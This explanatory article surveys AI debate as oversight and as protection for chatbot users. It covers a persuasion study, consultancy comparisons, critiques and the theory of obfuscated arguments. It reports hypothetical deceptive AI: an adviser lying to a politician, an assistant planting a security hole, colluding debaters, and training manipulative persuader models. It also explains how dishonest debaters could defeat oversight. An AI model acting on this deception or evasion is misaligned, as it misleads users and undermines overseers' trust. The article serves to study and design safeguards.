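# Two-sided AI debate as a safeguard for users' beliefs

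## What two-sided AI debate for users is and where the idea came from

In two-sided AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person then decides between them. AI safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, developed the format as a training method that would let people supervise systems more knowledgeable than themselves. A newer proposal would bring these debates to ordinary chatbot users. Most of them ask one assistant and hear one case, so a second system arguing the other side might protect them from a persuasive falsehood.

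The proposal has become more pressing because AI systems now persuade better than skilled people do, at least in writing. The main evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The study covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments with preregistered analyses. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a randomly assigned partner, and then rated the position again. The partner was either a human persuader or a leading AI model instructed to persuade by supplying information, and participants did not learn which. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. A control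 group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the shift in ratings beyond that group's.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
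| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

To help the debaters, the researchers let them vote on which positions to argue, paid them for an average of eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of the debaters spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group's, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

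Without restrictions, the models wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models' lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. Participants could barely tell good information from bad, because the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the partner had made things up.

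An opponent that could check claims as fast as they arrive would do what these listeners could not. It would also add more claims, and the researchers warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to work out what matters. None of the four experiments put a second persuader into the conversation, so we don't know whether one would have helped. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. When the researchers surveyed participants from the three attitude experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. The lasting effect of a single conversation was therefore small, but nobody yet knows what effect hundreds of conversations with the same assistant would have.

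### How a debate runs

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a supplement improves sleep. An ordinary assistant would give its answer. A debate system first turns the question into a yes-or-no proposition, such as "this supplement improves sleep in healthy adults". It then assigns each answer to an advocate, an AI system that argues for that answer whether or not it is true. The advocates can be two copies of the same model. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, explains debate with a similar example, in which two copies of a model that has read every biomedical paper argue over whether a new cancer drug is effective.

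Assigning the sides may seem perverse, since the "yes" advocate has to argue yes even if the same model, asked plainly, would have answered no. An audience member raised this objection with the AI researcher Samuel Bowman at a talk on debate research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, pointing out that peer review gets at the truth by having people defend claims they believe. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, replied that when a person wants to argue for something, we can usually assume they believe it, but we can't be sure that a model choosing its own side will choose the one its evidence best supports. He thought the situation was closer to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect and courts rely on adversarial evidence for that reason.

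The advocates open either at the same time or in turn. If they write at the same time, neither gains from going second, but their openings may address different points. For example, one might describe a trial in which people reported falling asleep sooner while the other discusses side effects. If they alternate, the second speaker can answer the first directly, but no one can answer the last speaker. Bowman's group began its work with language models using the simplest form, in which each side wrote one long essay and had to guess what the other would argue.

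The format's main benefit is supposed to come from rebuttal, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. The "no" advocate might point out that the trial had forty participants and no placebo group. The "yes" advocate then has to produce a better trial or make a weaker claim. Bowman's debaters have to back factual claims with something the listener can inspect, such as a link to a scientific paper or code the listener can run. In the supplement case, the user could open the trial and check the number of participants.

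The user can also interrupt, for example to ask whether either side knows of a trial in people over sixty, and both advocates must respond. Bowman describes his group's format, a free conversation between the two debaters and the listener, as a departure from earlier, more rigid versions of debate.

Then the user decides. In experiments, the person who hears the advocates and picks an answer is called the judge, though some researchers use a weaker AI model instead. Bowman's judges report how confident they are, and he wants them to stay at 50–50 when neither side has made a complete case, even if one side argued much better. He would accept many unresolved debates to keep wrong verdicts rare. A user can also suspend judgment about the supplement, but they still have to decide whether to buy it.

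### Training signal or help for a user

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to train AI models in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They were working on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on tasks that the supervisor cannot do. In Bowman's version of the method, the judge's confidence sets the reward for reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. Over many debates, the models learn what wins. If true answers win more often, training favours honest and checkable argument, and the developer gets a model whose answers deserve more trust.

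The judge's belief after any one debate hardly matters to that scheme. When a user asks about a supplement, though, the whole purpose of a debate is to inform what the user believes, and the debate doesn't change any model.

Almost all the evidence on AI debate comes from experiments that researchers designed with AI training in mind. The results carry over to users only if several conditions hold, including that ordinary people share the kind of skill the judges have. In one study that Bowman describes, with people as both debaters and judges, members of the university's debate team took part for several hours a week over several months. They worked on questions about long stories, of which the judges saw only excerpts the debaters chose. Judges in this line of research also find out whether they got each question right. A chatbot user gets no such practice and may already have a stake in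 the answer, such as money spent on a supplement.

The errors have to matter in the same way in both uses, and they don't. A judge who errs at random in a third of debates still provides a usable training signal, because random errors average out over thousands of rewards, but a user who misjudges the one debate they hear is left with a false belief. The question also has to be one that evidence could settle. The supplement question meets this condition, but many questions people ask chatbots about politics or how to live do not.

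Bowman listed two doubts about the training use. He did not know whether judges who had practised on checkable questions would stay accurate on harder and stranger ones, or whether people have blind spots that no amount of correction removes. Both doubts are more serious for users, because nobody corrects their judgements.

### What researchers compare debate with

How much debate helps depends on what it is compared with. The usual comparison is what researchers call consultancy, in which one AI, with no opponent, argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time. In the supplement case, a coin toss would decide whether the user hears only the case for or only the case against. The judge can still ask questions. Bowman points out that the lone advocate, though biased, has some reason to cooperate, because a judge who notices evasion can rule against it. But the judge has to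 uncover far more through questioning, since nobody else will raise what the advocate leaves out.

In plain consultancy, a single AI is randomly assigned an answer to argue for, and half the time that answer is false. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it produced itself, which is much closer to how an everyday chatbot works. Open consultancy is harder for debate to beat because the AI may be right nine times in ten.

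The fair comparison for debate depends on the concern. If the user's assistant is honest but fallible, debate should be compared with open consultancy. If the company that sells the supplement also runs the chatbot, the user is worse off than in plain consultancy, because the chatbot always argues for the same side without disclosing that it is an advocate.

### From training method to protection for users

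Writers on online AI-risk forums extended debate from training models to protecting listeners. Davidson (2023), in *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, starts from a danger much like the one the Oxford experiments later measured. In one of his scenarios, a chatbot with users all over the world subtly turns them against the people who warn about AI. He lists debate among the standard remedies, with developers rewarding one AI for convincing a human that another AI is being manipulative. This debate would be about the other system's conduct. In the supplement example, it would directly address whether the assistant misled the user, and only indirectly whether the supplement works.

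He fears that debaters on both sides might manipulate the listener, so his own proposal is to train models that detect manipulation. In a secure setting, developers would first train a "persuader" model to convince people of statements already known to be true or false, by manipulation if that works. A second model would analyse the transcripts and describe the techniques in terms people can understand. Developers would then train narrow detector models to recognise those techniques, and repeat the cycle with each new generation of AI. Detectors could flag manipulation by either side while a person judges a debate. Where a full debate is impractical, and he gives chatbots as an example, a detector would monitor the conversation without an opposing debater. Developers could also use the detectors' findings to steer models toward what he calls asymmetric techniques, which work much better for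 truths than for falsehoods and would make debates easier to judge.

Davidson expected modest gains and no protection against vastly superhuman systems. He also conceded a gap, which he credits Daniel Kokotajlo with pointing out. An assistant can mislead users by never mentioning anything good about a group it wants to undermine, and no single answer then contains a manipulative technique to detect. An opposing advocate should do better here because its job is to bring up what the other side omits.

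Commenters on the post raised problems that also apply to debate. Wei Dai asked how the method could work for philosophy, where nobody has a list of statements known to be true to train a detector on. Lukas Finnveden answered that habits of reasoning learned on checkable questions might transfer, and Dai replied that philosophical reasoning may be a different kind of thinking. Roger Dearnaley objected that a catalogue of techniques that reliably deceive people would help criminals and autocrats, and he compared the project to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. A product built on advocates trained purely to win arguments would draw a similar objection.

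A later LessWrong post, *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, proposes safeguards that don't involve debate. It assumes that neither people nor automated systems can easily detect manipulation, the opposite of what Davidson's detectors require, so it tries to limit how a persuasive AI can communicate with people. A weaker model would rephrase the stronger one's output. Users would receive only text, at a rate of less than one message every four minutes, and would take an hour's break after each hour of use. The main recommendation concerns staff at AI companies. Only a few "model whisperers", with no power over the company's other systems, would talk to a newly trained model. They would work in pairs with differing backgrounds, and one would approve the model's replies before the other saw them, so the second opinion would come from a human colleague.

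The limit on message rate has some experimental support. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, slowing the AI removed its advantage over the debaters. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and the listener still heard only one side.

The forum post closest to the user-facing idea is *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, from early 2026. It imagines a busy politician whose AI adviser, after months of reliable service, falsely reports that a trusted human aide is disloyal. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. Asking one assistant to argue against itself offers no protection in such a case, which is the clearest reason to want an independent second advocate. The post recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch one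 another's lies and report them to people. It doesn't go as far as endorsing debate as a cure, because the two systems might collude, neither might be able to see what the other had told the politician, or a politician who watched them argue might simply pick one to trust.

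## Three views of what a second advocate does for the user

A politician who hears two AI advisers argue and then just picks one to trust gains little from hearing the second. Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. Supporters of debate expect an opponent to bring most users nearer the truth, while sceptics expect the more persuasive system to win whichever side it argues. A third option is to replace the debate with one accurate assistant and something that checks its answers.

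### The case for an opponent

Supporters start from the user's lack of knowledge. Someone may reason perfectly well about the sleep supplement and still have no idea that the main trial lacked a placebo group. Their argument goes like this:

1. Users often can't tell that an answer is false, or that it leaves out something important, because the system that wrote it knows more than they do.
2. An opposing system that knows just as much can find the false claim or the missing fact, and it gains by pointing it out.
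3. Keeping up a lie is harder than refuting one.
4. People can recognise many flaws that they could not have found themselves.
5. Users who hear both advocates will therefore usually end nearer the truth than users who hear only one.

The premise about lies is the central claim of *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which adds that only experience can show whether it holds in a particular setting. The paper illustrates the value of an opponent with a question about where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the listener leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer. The first system then points out that the listener's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The listener can easily judge both points but might not have thought of them without the debate.

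An opponent may also help before it replies. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe debate as a setting in which neither debater can get away with a claim that the other can convincingly refute, so a debater that expects a reply has reason not to make such claims. Like Bowman, they compare debate with a trial, in which each party has a "zealous advocate" and the contest between them is meant to bring out the best evidence. A court that hears mainly one party may never learn of evidence that would have changed its verdict. Michael and colleagues attribute many of the errors their judges made after hearing a single advocate to such omissions.

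Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, applied the argument to people who already hold strong opinions about COVID-19. A single adviser can entrench a person's mistake by agreeing with them, or provoke resistance by disagreeing. With two advocates, the person always hears one that agrees with them and one that disagrees. Participants in the experiment judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, though Rahman and colleagues caution that results may differ outside a controlled study.

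Some supporters want more from debate than correct answers. Bowman hopes that the person will understand why an answer is right, so that they don't have to defer to the model. Beth Barnes, who has run debate experiments with people, described a more ambitious goal on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021). She wants to extract everything a model knows, or else create an overseer that knows it too.

Supporters also accept that the argument has conditions. Irving and colleagues say the two systems must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to assume to rely on debate when training a very capable model. An online summary of the sketch lists two of these assumptions. One is that debaters cannot win with obfuscated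 arguments, which are false arguments split into so many plausible steps that the opponent cannot locate the error, even knowing that there is one. Buhl and colleagues believe that a new set of debate rules avoids this problem, although those rules need a further technical assumption. The other is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people judge, which means a user must be a good judge of whatever they ask.

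### The case that debate is still persuasion

Sceptics can accept that an opponent will find the flaw. They doubt that the listener will see it as one. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, address the idea of showing users competing arguments directly. They say that it "sounds effective" but "would not necessarily diminish persuasion risk". Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

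1. People judge arguments partly by features that have nothing to do with truth, such as length, technical vocabulary and what they heard first.
2. An advocate for a false answer can use these features as easily as an advocate for a true one.
3. Giving the other side a chance to reply does not cancel their effect.
4. Adding an advocate can therefore change which side wins without making the true side more likely to win.

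In the supplement debate, the "no" advocate might correctly report in one sentence that the trial had no placebo group. The "yes" advocate might answer with four paragraphs about receptor affinity and sleep architecture, and the user might think this answer is better because it is longer and more technical. When Liu and colleagues gave one side of a debate such features, verdicts moved toward that side whether or not it was right. They expect greater danger in ordinary use because a chatbot that knows its user could tailor its rhetoric to them, on purpose or by accident. Their experiment involved no such tailoring.

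Liu and colleagues do not think debate is hopeless, however. They suggest asking listeners to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before deciding, much as courts and debating competitions use checklists and scoring criteria to make verdicts more consistent. Nobody yet knows whether this would protect a user who wants a quick answer.

Wei Dai's objection to Davidson's detectors, that philosophy offers no list of known truths to train them on, points to a problem that checklists would not solve. It extends to moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. Applied to debate, his doubts lead to this argument:

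1. Nobody understands clearly which arguments on such questions are good and which are manipulative.
2. Some manipulative techniques may work only on philosophical questions, so practice on other subjects would not reveal them.
3. Neither the user nor the developer could therefore tell a debate that enlightened the user from one that misled them.

Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, goes further and suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require "solving metaphilosophy", or working out what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. He lists this among several problems and thinks at least one of them will probably remain unsolved without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. He is writing about AI persuasion in general, but his remarks bear on debate for users because people already ask chatbots moral questions.

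Questions with well-established answers raise the opposite problem. If the system assigns an advocate to each answer, a user who asks whether vaccines cause autism will hear a capable argument that they do. The user may infer from this that experts disagree, and become less sure of something true. Giving two sides equal room when the evidence strongly favours one is called false balance.

Irving and colleagues saw a related danger in their own scheme. Debate would be useless if a system could always win by claiming that nobody can know anything for certain. They therefore wanted the judge to reward a system for admitting ignorance, but only if it could successfully argue that the ignorance was justified. They conceded that developers could detect only some of the ways this balance might fail. An advocate against the supplement could exploit the same weakness by demanding a better trial each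 time the other side produced one.

### The case for one accurate assistant and a critic

The remaining argument questions whether the user needs two opposing cases at all:

1. A developer can train an assistant that is right much more than half the time.
2. If each answer gets its own advocate, then on every question with one right answer, one system uses all its skill to argue for a wrong one.
3. A critic, which is an AI that checks another AI's answer and may agree or disagree with it, can catch errors without having to defend any.
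4. Users will therefore do better with an accurate assistant and a critic, or at least a warning when something looks wrong, than with two advocates.

Much of the support for this argument comes from people who favour debate. Irving and colleagues let the two systems choose their own answers, even the same one, and listed this as a reason for optimism under the heading "No one is forced to lie". They did not want to reward a system for fooling people. Michael and colleagues always assigned one side the right answer and the other a wrong one, which let them test whether judges could tell the difference. A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to run that test, but if its two systems choose the same wrong answer, the user will hear no opposition to it.

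Irving and colleagues also saw no need to hold debates after training. In their original proposal, the user hears from one assistant, which could simply state its answer, perhaps after an internal debate.

Davidson's detectors would give a version of the warning in this argument, and he thinks they would be cheap to run on a chatbot's replies. If an assistant trained to avoid manipulative techniques used such techniques anyway, the developer would treat that as evidence that its goals had gone wrong.

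He also describes a form of cross-examination that tests an assistant's honesty without asking the user to judge an argument. Suppose a coding assistant gives a good reason for some code it wrote, but its developers suspect that it wanted to create a security hole. They copy the assistant as it was just before it wrote the code and change the task so that the same code would no longer create the hole. If the copy writes something else, the assistant was probably lying. They give a second copy a task in which the code would still create the hole but the stated reason no longer applies. If that copy writes the same code anyway, that also suggests a lie. A critic could test a health assistant in the same way by asking a copy about the supplement after removing the trial that the assistant gave as its reason.

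Michael and colleagues discuss the inquisitorial court, the human institution closest to this arrangement. In such a court, a neutral magistrate interested only in the truth runs the investigation and presents the evidence. Critics of courts with opposing advocates complain that these courts favour the more skilful or better-funded side and that zealous advocates distort the facts. Michael and colleagues answer that an AI could act as a neutral magistrate only if its developers could train it to seek the truth, which is the problem they hope debate will solve. Their answer is strong for questions that nobody can check, but weaker for the many everyday questions where developers already have reliable answers to train on.

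According to Liu and colleagues, earlier research found that AI labels, generic warnings and information about sources did not do enough to help people separate persuasive presentation from sound reasoning. This is evidence against relying on a general notice that AI can make mistakes, but weaker evidence against a critic that points out a specific flaw, such as a missing placebo group.

### Where the views part

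The three views depend to different degrees on whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Supporters need this to be true in practice, when messages are limited and the listener may be tired. Sceptics can agree that every lie has a refutation and still doubt that the refutation will persuade. Defenders of a single assistant depend on it less, since nobody has assigned a system to lie, but they need the critic to catch an assistant that lies anyway.

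**Do listeners follow the truth?** Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits what one already believes. They thought debate would work if people judged well enough, but left open whether people do. Some of their remedies, such as a majority vote among several judges, cannot help a user who decides alone. They also proposed checking a debate by asking listeners for their opinion after each statement. If each new statement still swings the listener's view at the end, the debate isn't working.

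Ngo (2021), in *Why I'm excited about Debate*, was fairly convinced by a claim from the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercer that explicit reasoning evolved mainly to win arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that the claim seemed "obviously false". Even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether a second advocate helps the user, because people who evolved to win arguments may be good at spotting a rival's weak points or may give in to a better speaker.

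The value of a second advocate depends on what the user would have instead. Michael and colleagues call plain consultancy a worst case and note that a real assistant may be right more often than the consultant. Liu and colleagues found that rhetoric can sway a listener who hears both sides. They compared debates only with other debates, so their results don't show whether that listener would have done better with one assistant.

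Rahman and colleagues suggest that hearing opposing arguments gives people a more realistic basis for confidence, while critics worried about false balance expect it to create unwarranted doubt. Both effects could make people less certain. That would be an improvement for someone who trusts a weak supplement trial, but not for someone who believes vaccines are safe, so an experiment has to measure belief in true and false claims separately.

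**Fair conditions may be hard to provide outside the laboratory.** In experiments, researchers choose clear questions and give both sides the same evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest using the same model for both advocates to remove differences in skill. But they warn that real questions are often ambiguous, and that an advocate could persuade a user to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the user's interests. A company that sells the supplement would have little reason to provide either an equal opponent or an honest critic.

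## The theoretical case that truth has an advantage in debate

Irving and colleagues' central claim about the debate game is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A system with a false answer must defend it against every true reply, while its opponent needs to expose only one fault. They hoped that, if the claim holds, training would reach an equilibrium, where neither system can gain by changing its strategy, and that both would then look for the most convincing true thing to say.

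Researchers supported the claim that truth has an advantage in debate with an argument from the theory of computation, which studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. Others later found a serious gap in that argument and closed part of it. Economists had asked a similar question about sellers and lobbyists decades earlier, and their models show more clearly what happens when the listener is naive.

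### What a limited judge can settle

The argument replaces the human judge with a computer program that must finish in a practical amount of time. Computer scientists take this to mean polynomial time, in which the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can settle questions it can answer by calculation, such as whether a column of figures adds up. If an untrusted helper gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as how to fill in a sudoku.

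A judge would struggle to check a claim that White can force a win from a given chess position, even with a proposed solution, because the answer depends on every reply Black could make, every answer White has to each reply, and so on, which is more than anyone could read. Instead, two AI systems can play the position out. The system that claims a win for White plays White, its opponent plays Black, and the judge only checks that the moves are legal and sees who wins. If both play perfectly, White wins exactly when the claim is true. Irving and colleagues make the same point with Go, where an amateur who can't evaluate a champion's move can still count the score at the end.

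Their theorem generalises the example to PSPACE, the class of questions a program could answer with a practical amount of memory, however long it took. For any question in this class, there is a polynomial-time judge with which two perfect debaters will reach the right answer in a practical number of statements. Most researchers think the class is much larger than the set of questions the judge could settle alone or by checking a helper's solution, though nobody has proved this.

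The theorem supports the claim about lies less strongly than it may seem to, because it assumes that debaters always find the best reply, and therefore that the opponent can find the flaw in any lie. Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### Narrowing a million steps to one

Most claims have no rules like those of chess, but two debaters can turn any long calculation into a game. One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose a system, the defender, claims there are 78,499. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but doesn't have time to test a million.

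The defender has to say how many of the primes it claims lie below 500,000. If it gives the true figure, 41,538, its total implies 36,961 primes in the upper half, which is one too many. If it says 41,539, its count for the lower half is wrong. The two counts must add up to a false total, so at least one of them is false, and the opponent, or challenger, points to it. The defender then has to split that half in the same way.

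Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough to reduce a million numbers to one. The judge tests that number and finds the defender's claim about it false. The judge has to do only simple addition and a single test. An honest defender is safe because its figure is right for whichever half the challenger attacks. The method also works for other step-by-step calculations. The defender states the result at the halfway point, and the challenger says which half contains the error.

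The judge may need to do very little of the work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which the defender writes down the result of every step at once and the challenger points to a faulty one. For a calculation with a million elementary operations, the judge reads about 23 bits. Twenty give the location of the disputed step, one gives the defender's result there, and two give the inputs to it. Only the judge's reading is reduced, since the defender still has to write a million results and the challenger has to search them. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

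Truth's advantage depends on the challenger knowing which half of the remaining argument contains the error. A challenger that picks the right half 95% of the time will reach the error in only 36% of 20-round debates. One that has to guess will reach it in about one in a million.

The method also assumes that each step has one right result. Irving and colleagues point out that it fails when steps involve chance, because a dishonest defender can choose the outcome of each random step so that each looks plausible but the whole sequence has almost no chance of happening. Much everyday evidence allows something similar. Whoever analyses the sleep supplement trial has to decide which participants to exclude, how to define falling asleep and how to treat people who dropped out. A defender could make defensible choices that all favour the supplement, and a challenger who can dispute only one of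 them would have little to show the judge.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described what happened when people debated physics problems. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debate problems were beyond them. At first the dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks, such as evading questions or using a vague word and deciding later what it meant. Rule changes dealt with many of these. For example, to stop a debater from shifting meanings, the opponent could question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the debater used the word. With AI debaters, a saved copy of the model could take the teammate's place.

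But the researchers found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 equally plausible subclaims, all of which must hold, and exactly one is false. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because they solved the problem another way, but neither knows which subclaim is false. If the challenger picks one for the judge to check, it has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge finds that the challenged subclaim is true. To have a 95% chance of catching the error, the judge would have to check 95 subclaims, which is nearly all the work that debate was supposed to save. Repeatedly halving the set of subclaims doesn't help either, because the challenger has to guess which half contains the error each time, and its chance of guessing right about seven times in a row is roughly 1%.

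Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it has factors other than one and itself, but doesn't reveal them. A dishonest defender could still claim that it has no such factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a challenger that could always tell which one is false would be able to find the factors by repeatedly halving the search range. Much of the world's encryption relies on nobody being able to factor numbers this large.

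They didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. A judge could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it, and would then see that failing to find a fault in the defender's argument is little evidence that the argument is sound. The physics problems were worse because the honest arguments looked much the same as the dishonest ones. One honest argument already ran to about 30 subclaims with less than half of it written out, and a single error could have undone it. A dishonest challenger could object that there was a mistake somewhere but that it couldn't say where, which is also what an honest challenger has to say about an obfuscated argument. Nearly every step the judge might check would be true in both the honest argument and the obfuscated one.

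Part of the problem is that experts often have good reasons for a belief that they can't explain in steps a beginner can check. A commenter suggested that the honest debater should open a new debate about whether the other side's argument is suspicious. Barnes replied that the expert might have only a sense, from long practice, that this way of approaching the problem gets messy. A pharmacologist who distrusts a mechanism proposed for the supplement could be in the same position.

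The physics evidence is informal. The researchers reported examples without win rates, members of their own circle took part in many of the debates, and Barnes said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Years later she said that such arguments might be rare in practice, and that the honest debaters might have done better by offering several independent lines of evidence. Theorists have nonetheless taken the problem seriously, and Buhl and colleagues call it the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict of a full examination.

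### Rules that answer obfuscation

One repair is to require the defender to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check, so the challenger can go through them all and point to a bad one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that the honest side can then win with a practical amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. In the paper's example, an AI drafts a long contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions, and a person would need to read only a few sentences of it.

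The same work gives a theoretical reason for having two debaters. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that a judge who can question a single untrusted helper can solve any problem in PSPACE. But the proof requires the problem to have an exact mathematical definition. If part of the problem is a human judgement, which a program can ask for but can't look inside, the theorem fails. With two competing helpers, the judge can check answers efficiently again.

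*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach its conclusion by a short process of its own, while an argument that people could check would be too long for it to write out. In the supplement example, the AI might rely on a trained sense of which trial designs tend to exaggerate effects, and the checkable argument would have to justify that sense from the beginning.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to keep the argument short. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it gets the direction right, and loses if it gets the direction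 wrong. At the end, a person judges the last subclaim directly.

In the example with 100 subclaims, the estimator can report that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 99% chance of being true, which is still consistent with the conclusion being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, in which case the estimate is off by one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing. The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because the prover now has to find a mistake in the estimates.

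However, an honest prover has the same difficulty with a sound argument that needs all 100 steps. A dishonest estimator can again put each step at 99%, and the prover can never show an error larger than one percentage point. The sound chain can't be distinguished from the broken one under the rules, so neither gets credit. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, meaning one in which small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion.

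*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument's stability with a number, ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if shifting the probability of every subclaim by at most ε can overturn the conclusion with a probability of at most ρ times ε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn it, at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong, so ρ = 4. A chain of 100 necessary steps has ρ = 100. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which came from how that version defined stability.

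Several limits remain even for stable arguments. The computation that the proof allows the estimator includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims it has to consider at once. For 100 subclaims this factor would be 2^300, so the prover would have to present them in several layers of a few each. The estimator also has to know what the prover knows, and Irving wrote in the discussion of the 2025 post that this condition fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem, since the protocol doesn't solve the physics examples that raised the concern.

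*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) illustrates the trade-off with rules that give the challenger two options. If it can show that the argument is too fragile, the defender loses at once. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose the defender says that two-thirds of the published papers support its conclusion, and the conclusion is false. A random pick among those papers then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of landing on a false statement, and eleven picks would catch the lie more than 95% of the time. If the defender claims only 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper would reverse the verdict, so the challenger would have to check all 50.

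The number of runs needed multiplies when subclaims have subclaims of their own. With three layers that each allow a 1 in 4 chance, a single run catches the lie 1 time in 64, and it takes about 190 runs to reach a 95% chance of catching it. Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do substantially better if the only information about how people judge is the judgements they give when asked. For a chain of 100 necessary steps, the 1% chance is therefore close to the best debate can achieve, unless someone finds more structure to exploit.

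Their challenger needs to understand how the argument fits together and make random spot checks, as an auditor would, but it doesn't have to be clever at finding errors. A second debater may not even be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover, and according to Li and colleagues, proofs of this general kind can work when the conclusion would survive errors in a small share of the human judgements. For the supplement, the theory is more favourable to the claim that most good trials found an improvement than to the claim that the compound reaches the brain, binds to the right receptor, stays there all night and therefore improves sleep. An honest assistant with a random checker might also handle the claim about trials without an opponent.

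### What economists found about competing advocates

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) assumed instead that parties can withhold evidence but can't forge it. The supplement's seller could keep quiet about a bad trial, or say only that some users slept better, but could not invent a trial.

A sophisticated buyer needs only one such seller. Suppose the supplement adds between 0 and 30 minutes of sleep, and the buyer knows the seller can prove the figure. The buyer treats silence as a bad sign, so a seller whose product adds 30 minutes will prove it. Silence then implies less than 30 minutes, which gives a seller whose product adds 29 a reason to prove that too. The same reasoning applies at each lower figure, until only sellers whose products add no sleep stay silent.

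Few chatbot users listen this way. A naive listener, in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, believes the evidence that parties present and infers nothing from what they leave out. A lone seller can easily mislead such a person. Competition protects naive listeners if, whenever they are heading for a wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and has the evidence to persuade them of it. In the supplement debate, if the full evidence is against buying, the "no" advocate gains by producing the trials that the "yes" advocate left out. The user doesn't need to know that those trials exist or to suspect anyone's motives.

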